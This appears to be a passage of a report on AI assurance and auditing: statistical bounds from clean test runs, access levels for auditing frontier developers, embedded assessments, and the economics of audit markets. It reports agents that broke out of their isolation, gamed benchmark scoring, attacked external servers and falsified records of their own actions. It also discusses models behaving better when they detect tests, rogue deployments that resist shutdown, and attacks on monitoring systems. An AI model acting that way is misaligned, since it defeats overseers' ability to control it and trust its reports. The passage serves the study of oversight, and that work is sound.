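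Combining a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's tests makes sense because each covers a weakness in the other. A SOC 2 examination would not normally reveal whether the interview assistant invents policies, but AIUC's tests could. Their results apply only to the version AIUC tested. An accountant who checks that the firm logs and approves every change can help a customer work out whether that version is still in use.

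The pairing does not determine how much of a product the assessors examine. In *Schellman CEO*, Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), calls the pairing promising but warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement if major risks fall outside an assessment's scope. Schellman sells AI assurance, so Desai has little commercial reason to exaggerate this problem.

### What 900 clean tests would show

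KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to obtain an AIUC-1 certificate. The certificate covers aIQ Capture, an AI agent platform that KPMG developed. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests in areas including invented facts, conversations in high-risk fields, unsafe content and prompt injections. The announcement omits the number of failures, the pass mark and the version.

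Even a perfect score would leave some uncertainty. If an agent fails in a share *p* of uses, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a hypothetical agent passes all 900 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 ÷ 900, or about 0.33%. At that rate, it would fail about 330 times in 100,000 uses. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 900 tests cannot establish that.

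If the tester finds failures and nobody fixes them, the bound rises.

| Failures in 900 tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33% | 330 |
| 1 | 0.53% | 530 |
| 3 | 0.86% | 860 |
| 10 | 1.9% | 1,900 |

The bound is also weaker for each kind of failure than for all of them together. If the tester divided the 900 tests equally among five risks, each would get 180 tests, and finding no failures would give a bound of about 1.7% for each risk. A customer who cares mostly about data leaks therefore needs to know how many of the tests covered them.

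Whether 0.33% is acceptable depends on the harm. An employer might tolerate 330 clumsy answers in 100,000 conversations, but not 330 cancelled interviews. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the tester would need 300,000 tests without a failure. Software can run that many, but the experts whom Singapore's testers found essential could not check them all. For rare and serious harms, restricting what the agent can do may be more practical, for example by requiring a recruiter to approve every cancellation.

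### When the bound is wrong

The formula requires independent tests. A tester might write 90 attacks and word each one ten different ways to get 900 cases. If an agent that resists an attack in one wording resists it in all ten, the tester has learned only as much as from 90 tests, and the bound is 3.3% instead of 0.33%.

The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose the assistant fails in 0.1% of conversations in English and 10% of those in other languages, and that 5% of applicants write in another language. In 100,000 conversations it will fail about 595 times, and about 500 of those failures will affect applicants who do not write in English. A tester who used only English could easily find no failures and would miss most of the harm. A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested.

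Grading errors weaken the bound and are hard to rule out. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, a clean run of 900 conversations gives a bound of about 0.42% instead of 0.33%. A person could check the grader by rereading 50 of the conversations it passed. Even if they found no mistakes, up to 6% of the passes could still be failures by the same 3 ÷ *n* rule, which is far too many to support a bound of 0.33%. Testers can check the grader more efficiently by giving it a separate set of known failures and counting how many it catches. But if that set contains no failures of some type, such as subtly discriminatory questions, they will not learn whether the grader can detect that type.

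Attackers are a bigger problem because they do not choose their words at random. Even one who did would have a good chance of success against an agent with a failure rate of 0.33%. With 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.0033)^300 ≈ 63%

Real attackers can learn from each refusal and refine prompts that nearly worked. Once they find a prompt that makes the assistant reveal applicants' addresses, they can use it repeatedly and share it. One person could then copy the whole database even if the failure rate among ordinary users stayed close to zero.

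A failure rate is a poor measure of security against attack. Customers learn more from how much time skilled attackers spent on the system, what access they had and how far they got. "Four specialists worked for two weeks and could not obtain another applicant's data" is still a limited claim, but a customer can compare that effort with the effort a real attacker might make. A fixed set of attacks is still useful for checking that known weaknesses have not returned.

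### Why a test result expires

Testing provides evidence of what the product did, which neither a policy nor a management-system certificate can provide. But that evidence applies only to the system the tester examined, and a company can replace that system in an afternoon. A new prompt could make the assistant more helpful to both applicants and attackers. The supplier might also update the underlying model without the company changing anything. AIUC's submission lists changes that should lead to a new assessment of the affected parts, including changes to the model, prompts, data sources, tools and permissions.

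Quarterly retests shorten the gap but can still leave most versions untested. A firm that releases a new version every week will release about 13 in a quarter, and a retest might cover only one. A small retest can also miss problems in the version it covers. If an update raises the failure rate to 1%, a retest of 100 cases has a 37% chance of finding no failures, compared with about 5% for a retest of 300. A firm could avoid most of the delay by running automated tests before every release and leaving the quarterly retest to outsiders, who can look for new kinds of failure.

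A result can also go out of date even if the software hasn't changed. Attackers may publish a new technique, or the firm may sell the assistant to a hospital whose applicants ask about professional licences. AIUC's reasons for reassessment include new threats and new groups of customers.

If a vendor offers an employer an AIUC-1 certificate for the interview assistant, the employer could start with the most recent quarterly retest, as Zeltser recommends, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. It could then ask how many tests covered each kind of harm, how many failed and who graded them. It could also compare the configuration in the test report with the one it is about to buy. If the model, prompt or permissions differ, the employer should ask for a new test before letting the assistant cancel interviews.

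## Audits of frontier AI developers

The interview assistant runs on a model that the CV-screening firm rents from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A tester can examine the assistant thoroughly and still learn little about the developer. The same model may also write software, answer medical questions and search for security flaws, and nobody can write test cases for every use.

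Developers also keep secret much of what an auditor would want to see. They want to keep their training methods from competitors, and a detailed description of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. As a result, frontier companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Companies that build on a model, such as the CV-screening firm, rarely get the information they need to test it properly in their own setting.

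Developers also use their models before they sell them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers increasingly rely on their most capable models for safety-critical tasks and to automate parts of their research. An AI agent working inside the company can cause harm before any customer has seen the model. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

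Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Auditors who examine only one part risk an "abstraction error", the paper's term for judging the whole from a part. For example, a model may pass every test and still be easy to steal from the company's servers.

### What an outsider can learn with different access

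A tester with only public access can test the released product and read what the company publishes. If the product refuses to write a computer virus, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or only declines to use it. The difference matters because an attacker may find a way around the refusal. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) adds that usage limits may prevent testers from running enough tests for a reliable result, and that the result comes too late to influence the release.

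A developer can give evaluators access to the model before release. With black-box access, they send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The developer may also switch off filters or supply a version that doesn't refuse requests. With grey-box access, evaluators see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, they see all of these numbers and can train the model further, which may bring out abilities that prompts alone do not.

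An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can find ones that repeated questioning might miss. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer to a dangerous technical question 2% of the time. An evaluator who asks the question 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing that answer (0.98^50). An evaluator with grey-box access can read the 2% probability directly.

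Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Evaluators could work out a model's size from its output probabilities, misuse a version that doesn't refuse requests, or take know-how to a competitor. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

An assessor with access to the model still cannot see how the company uses it. An assessor needs access to a monitoring system, its records and the people who run it to find out whether anyone reads its alerts. Charnock, Williams and colleagues call such work an embedded assessment, in which outsiders get roughly the same access as an employee, usually in the company's offices. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit, carried out the first in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks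 attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

| Access | What an outsider can establish | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public product and documents | How the released product behaves with its safeguards on, and what the company claims | The model's full abilities, and anything that happens before release |
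| The model, before release | Dangerous abilities that the tests bring out, with and without safeguards | How the company uses and monitors the model internally |
| Records, staff and internal systems | Whether staff followed the company's rules in the areas examined, and whether its controls withstand an attack | Whatever lies outside those areas or the company conceals |

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. But he also worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for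 cultural capture". Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors also work on site, so companies and assessors have models for managing the problem.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed their companies to embedded assessments, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised an ongoing arrangement. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They would start with how developers monitor their internal agents, what they permit those agents to do, and whether the models show tendencies such as deception.

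### The EU code and "appropriate" access

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". They must give these evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or a more innovative process, but the code does not specify which methods belong to each.

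Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to fill this gap with three access levels. They match black-box access and minimal information to best practice, and consider this level suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model. They match grey-box access and substantial information to the state of the art, and suggest this level for a model with a significant jump in abilities. White-box access and comprehensive information would be the innovative option, for instance when a release decision depends on the results.

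This is their interpretation, not the European Commission's. If it is right, a developer could satisfy the code in some cases by letting outsiders send prompts and read answers. A customer who hears that independent experts evaluated a model "under the EU code" would still have to ask what access those experts had. The code also asks for evaluations of models, which are narrower than audits of companies.

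### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences visible. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI systems, so they stand to gain from a larger market for audits but also have experience of what is practical.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | When it might be feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
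|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, its chain of thought, a few internal documents | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, any process or decision, internal messages about safety | Possibly early 2027, if large investments begin soon |
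| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus training data, tamper-evident logs and the computing hardware itself | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

At AAL-1, auditors test for dangerous abilities and read what the company gives them. After three weeks, they might report that they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They would catch abilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. But they largely take the company's statements at face value, so the company could hide a second, more capable model from them. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call this an audit.

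At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, check that the model they are auditing is the one customers use, and compare decision records with what staff tell them. They could then confirm that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model, which is a control claim. They should notice carelessness and selective reporting of good results. A company could still conceal a training run, a well-planned fraud, or problems in systems the auditors did not sample.

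At AAL-3, auditors may examine anything, and an oversight body can inspect the auditors' own work. Auditors also check how the company used its computing power, much as an auditor could have compared PIP's silicone purchases with the number of implants it made. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips, which gives it 876 million chip-hours a year, and its records of training, customer use and idle time add up to 700 million. A training run on 20,000 chips for 90 days takes about 43 million chip-hours, so the missing 176 million would be enough for four undisclosed runs of that size. To deceive auditors at this level, a company would have to tamper with the monitoring equipment or get several parties to collude.

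At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company is trying to deceive them. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, test chips for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers who report hidden computers. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Even these auditors could miss an entirely new method of evasion, hardware altered before delivery or an unknown flaw in the cryptography that protects the logs.

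In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Assessors have since seen more internal systems than AAL-1 requires, but only for days or weeks and in narrow areas. No published assessment appears to meet AAL-2 in full, although the estimated date for reaching it has passed.

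The broadest attempt so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and private information on how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it hard to shut down. It expected agents to become more capable of preventing shutdown within months.

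Any participant could have left the exercise at any point without METR telling the public. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed, but not whether another withdrew after seeing an unfavorable draft. New York employers leave the same gap in the record when they pay for a bias audit and then don't post it.

### Safety cases and their weak points

Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at AAL-2 and above to check a company's safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. For example, a developer might claim that staff can use a new agent without serious risk to outside computers. It could argue that the agent cannot reach the internet and that a monitor would stop it if it did, and provide test results for both safeguards.

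An auditor can examine each test and whether the argument's conclusion follows from the results. Suppose the agent gets past the barrier in 1% of attempts and the monitor misses 10% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, about 0.1% of attempts succeed undetected. If an agent that gets past the barrier can also alter the records the monitor reads, the figure could be as high as 1%, even though both test results were correct.

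How much outsiders can learn from a safety case depends on whether the developer lets them see the evidence as well as the argument.

An outside reviewer can check whether a developer's written argument supports its conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR (2026) found that this section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, because of how the questions were worded, and because people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. METR also thought the argument overlooked one way research could accelerate substantially.

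The reviewers did not need to run tests to find these weaknesses. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the section relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, so it had to take less on trust than a reader with only the published text would. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

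### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine what its agents had done. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August, and METR reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

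OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark that tests hacking skills, and had intended to isolate them from one another. METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. According to METR, agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scoring, and the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scoring worked rather than at stealing the answers.

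The transcripts were a main source of evidence, but in roughly 7% of them, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. METR saw only small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler cases.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, for which it supplied about 285 transcripts selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check for completeness, METR picked 100 messages at random and checked whether the collection included the agents that had written them. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, up to 3% could still have been missing even if all 100 messages had matched.

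METR lists several limits on its work:

- **Scope.** METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. These did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its repairs would be enough or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.
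- **Access.** METR could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had locked away from its own researchers too. METR could read what the agents had done, but not test what they would do under different instructions. It also had to request data instead of collecting them from OpenAI's systems.
- **Analysis.** The transcripts were too long to read, so METR gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents in the incident. They made mistakes, and one of them described an agent's plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.
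- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, whereas METR's private report had over 100.

METR found no specific case in which its analysis agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model could have reduced the risk of an undetected lie.

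METR also admits that it knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of its decisions. It stands by its conclusions. The conclusions are credible as an account of what the agents did, because the investigators read raw records, questioned nine OpenAI researchers and got more data when they asked. They provide almost no evidence that OpenAI's agents are now under control, since OpenAI never asked METR to assess that.

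### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

An audit can make a company safer only if somebody fixes the problems it finds. Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of such fixes in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 findings about frontier models.

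They classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning that the finding concerned an identifiable model or developer and could point to a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

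The 86% may include problems that companies addressed. A company may repair a weakness without announcing it, or withhold details that would help attackers, and the study would count either as no documented response. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems without a documented response, the true share without a repair would be 43%. Casper has co-written several of the proposals for stronger outside assessment, including Brundage and colleagues' paper, so he is not neutral on whether the present system works.

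The study is stronger evidence that outsiders usually cannot check what happened after an evaluation. When an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor finds a major failure, the certifier must verify the correction before it grants a certificate. Nobody has a similar duty after most evaluations of frontier models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer should publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress. The same assessor could then rerun the failed test.

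### Models that recognise tests

Even full access to a model is of limited use if the model behaves differently under examination. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied the apparent identity of the person asking. Krywko reports that the effects on the models' behaviour were small on average, but that when the person appeared to work for an AI company, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical.

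A small average effect can still matter in a test for rare failures. Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. It will then fail only 0.2% of tests. The chance that it passes 300 tests without a failure is:

0.998^300 ≈ 55%

If a model with a true failure rate of 2% did not recognise that it was being tested, its chance of passing all 300 tests would be 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. If it passed them all because it recognised them, the 3 ÷ *n* rule would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 1%, half the true rate. Adding more tests that are equally recognisable would not correct the error.

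Older models sometimes revealed in their chain of thought that they had recognised the person they were talking to, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models. An auditor who finds no mention of a test in the reasoning therefore has less reason than before to conclude that the model did not suspect one. The reasoning can also be hard to follow. At OpenAI, METR found that short extracts were difficult to interpret without a lot of the surrounding text.

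Chiodo would sample the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed, for example in its everyday work. Steinhardt objects that this does not help to anticipate new problems. Records from real work can show whether the good behaviour in a test continues afterwards, but only a test can show what an agent would do in a situation that has not yet arisen. An auditor needs access to the company's internal records to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real work.

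### Short deadlines and control over publication

Realistic tests take time to build. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. To test an agent that works for hours with files and software, an evaluator has to build a convincing simulated workplace. Yet Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they have little time to investigate odd results or check for faulty tests, which can lead them to overstate a danger or miss one.

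Many evaluators also need the developer's agreement before they publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) distinguishes cases in which evaluators may publish independently, after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text, from cases in which the company summarizes their findings itself. A company's summary can be accurate but omit the result that matters most to a customer.

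METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, because the four participants had no right to approve the publication as a whole. They could still remove or anonymise their own private information, and METR disclosed this only where it considered the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It says its need for good relations with the companies influenced such choices, though a careful researcher might also drop such claims for good reasons.

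Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting embedded evaluators publish freely, except that Anthropic could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. The company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards doubts that redactions will stay within these limits, and expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A developer needs some power to redact, since a report that explains how to defeat a safeguard could itself cause harm. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would let the evaluator state whether each redaction affects the conclusions, so that readers know when something important is missing.

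### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews are valuable only if staff feel free to answer. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the reasons are disputed and that contact with METR is part of the dispute.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but gave no further details of what they had done.

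The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

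Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an assessor can disclose something that a legitimate policy protects, and a company can use a broad confidentiality policy to punish an employee for being too frank. An outsider would need to see the policies and the messages to tell which happened.

The developer and the assessor could agree in writing, before an assessment starts, on what staff may disclose and who decides in doubtful cases. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend settling information-handling rules and legal protections in advance, though to protect the assessment as a whole. Such an agreement may matter more for the next assessment at OpenAI than it did in August. Whichever account is correct, employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information, and they may give an assessor shorter answers.

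## Who pays for assurance and what the market rewards

METR took no fee for investigating OpenAI's agents. Most assessors earn their income from fees, usually paid by the company they assess, so how much they check depends partly on what these companies are willing to buy.

### How large the market is

DSIT counted 524 British suppliers of AI assurance, of which only 84 specialise in it. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms and 33 are companies that adopted AI and do the assurance work in-house.

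DSIT put the suppliers' combined gross value added (GVA) at £1.01 billion, including £0.36 billion from the specialists. GVA is roughly a firm's sales minus what it spends on goods and services from other firms. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), an article from ICAEW, a British accountants' institute, gives the £1.01 billion as revenue, which would normally be higher than GVA.

The estimate comes from Frontier Economics, a consultancy that DSIT hired. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* explains that the projection for 2035 extends the growth of the previous five years. The government later published a much higher projection.

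| Figure | What it covers | Basis | Growth it implies from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1.01 billion in 2024 | GVA of the 524 British suppliers | Frontier Economics' estimate | – |
| £6.53 billion by 2035 | GVA of the British market | The last five years' growth continues | About 18% a year |
| £18.8 billion by 2035 | GVA of the British market | Companies overcome the barriers to adopting AI | About 30% a year |
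| $276 billion by 2030 | Worldwide market for software, hardware and services | A think tank's forecast | Not comparable |

The £18.8 billion figure appears in the UK government's 2025 roadmap, which does not show the calculation. According to the roadmap, the market could reach "over" £18.8 billion. A ministerial statement from the same day, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, has "as much as" £18.8 billion, which makes the figure a maximum rather than a minimum. The worldwide forecast comes from the Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024), which urges the government to support the industry.

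None of these figures covers audits alone, and DSIT does not split the £1.01 billion between advice and technical tools. According to the roadmap, third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. Higher sales of policy templates and monitoring software would increase the market's size even if outsiders tested no more systems.

### Prices and costs

Sellers usually quote a price for each client, so reliable price ranges are hard to find. In one public example, Delve reportedly offered a package that included a SOC 2 report for $6,000. The labour involved gives a rough guide to what a careful assessor would have to charge. The table assumes $1,500 for a day of skilled work, and the numbers of days are illustrative.

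| Product | Work for one more client | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| Template pack | Sending a file | Almost nothing |
| Readiness review | 3–10 days of interviews, reading and writing | $4,500–$15,000 |
| First certification audit of a management system | 8–20 days across both stages | $12,000–$30,000 |
| Technical tests of one application | 20–60 days, plus computing | $30,000–$90,000 |

The main cost of a template is writing it the first time. If a consultant spends $15,000 on a template pack and sells it to 500 clients, the cost is $30 per client. Language models have made even the first copy cheap, since they can draft a full set of policies in minutes and fill in the client's systems and job titles.

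Testing costs can't be spread across clients in this way. Each application has its own prompt, data and permissions, so the tester needs access to each one and new test cases for it. AI can write and grade many of these cases, which makes testing cheaper too, but some of the work still grows with the number of clients. If a person spends five minutes checking each of 900 test conversations for one client, that takes 75 hours, or 300 hours a year with quarterly retests. A tester with 500 clients would need 150,000 hours a year, or about 83 full-time staff.

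The UK government reports that assurance firms, particularly small ones, also struggle to attract and keep people with the right skills, and rely on in-house training. For investigations of frontier developers, computing can cost more than labour, as it probably did during METR's visit to OpenAI.

### Why buyers choose on price and speed

A buyer might still pay for the expensive product if it could see the difference. *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, describes what can happen when buyers can't, using the example of used cars. Only sellers know which cars are bad, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality falls, and then the price falls again.

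The same thing can happen to audits. Suppose a thorough audit costs $40,000 to carry out and is worth $60,000 to a buyer, while a superficial one costs $5,000 and is worth $10,000. If half the auditors are thorough and buyers can't tell which, a buyer will pay at most the average value:

0.5 × $60,000 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $35,000

That is less than a thorough audit costs, so thorough auditors leave the market or switch to superficial audits. Buyers then find only superficial audits and pay no more than $10,000. With these numbers, thorough auditors can stay in business only if buyers believe that at least 60% of auditors are thorough.

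The buyer of a bad audit may never find out that it was bad, because the audited tool can go for years without a visible failure, and even a good audit doesn't guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The driver of a bad used car, by contrast, will probably find out within months. Economists call products like audits credence goods, a term from Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Car repairs and medical treatment are common examples. A patient who recovers may not know whether the operation was necessary.

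Assurance has another problem that the used-car market does not, because the CV-screening firm pays for the audit but employers rely on it. Even if the firm can recognise a thorough auditor, it may prefer a quick one whose report satisfies employers just as well. Price and delivery date are easy to compare, and the firm can lose a sale if the report is late.

British evidence suggests that many buyers would struggle to compare assurance work. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 94% were familiar with compliance audits and performance testing, but only 62% with bias audits and 35% with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Being familiar with a term is also much easier than judging the work. The UK government calls the quality of AI assurance on the market "currently unclear", and Frontier Economics lists unequal information among four barriers to the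 market's growth.

Buyers have some protection against poor audits. Large companies can employ people to read test reports, and an auditor with many repeat clients has a reputation to protect. The UK government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying audit methods and accrediting firms to help buyers judge quality. It chose to start with individuals because it considered the market too immature for the other two. Buyers could learn from a professional certificate that an auditor can do good work, but not whether the auditor had enough time and access to do it for a particular client.

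### When softening a report pays

A capable auditor may still have a reason to write a weaker report than the evidence supports. Let *R* be the future fees it expects to lose if it is strict, *p* the chance that somebody exposes a softened report, and *L* what the auditor would then lose in clients, fines and damages. Softening pays if:

*R* > *p* × *L*

Suppose an auditor that softens its findings keeps $150,000 in future fees from the CV-screening firm, but has a 2% chance of being exposed, which would cost it $2 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × $2,000,000 = $40,000, so the auditor gains $110,000 on average by softening its findings. The expected loss equals the fees when the chance of exposure is $150,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 7.5%. Above that, the auditor is better off financially, on average, if it reports honestly.

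For AI audits, *p* may well be low. Few people rerun a vendor's bias test, and by the time someone does, the vendor may have changed the model. *L* can be small too. An audit firm with $100,000 in assets and almost no reputation can't lose $2 million, because it would go bankrupt first. Its *L* is $100,000, which is less than the fees at stake, so softening pays even if exposure is certain.

Selling advice as well as audits increases *R*. Perhaps only $30,000 of the $150,000 is for audits, and the rest is for designing the firm's controls. Without the advisory work, the auditor would risk an expected loss of $40,000 to protect $30,000 in fees, so softening would no longer pay. An assessor that designed a control also has to report its own mistake if the control fails. But a ban on advice is not always enough, because if the auditor could also save $30,000 by skipping tests, its total gain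 of $60,000 would exceed the expected loss and cheating would pay again.

For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues recommend restricting such non-audit services, disclosing financial ties and making payment independent of the result. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit and impose a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client. These measures mostly reduce *R*, while raising *p* requires someone to check the auditors' work.

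Bias need not be deliberate, although the inequality assumes that auditors calculate. Psychological research cited in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial even if they want to. Credit ratings provide some evidence that money matters as well. The paper describes a comparison of ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

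### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a different way of paying auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain highly polluting factories there had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured pollution during three visits a year and reported to the state regulator.

The system already had strict rules on paper. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, each team could audit only 15 factories a year, and the regulator could remove an auditor's licence for false reports. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost an estimated 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

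The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed about half in a new scheme with four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
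- **Bonuses.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had engineers check a sample of factories under the old rules. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors there reported that 7% of readings were above the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

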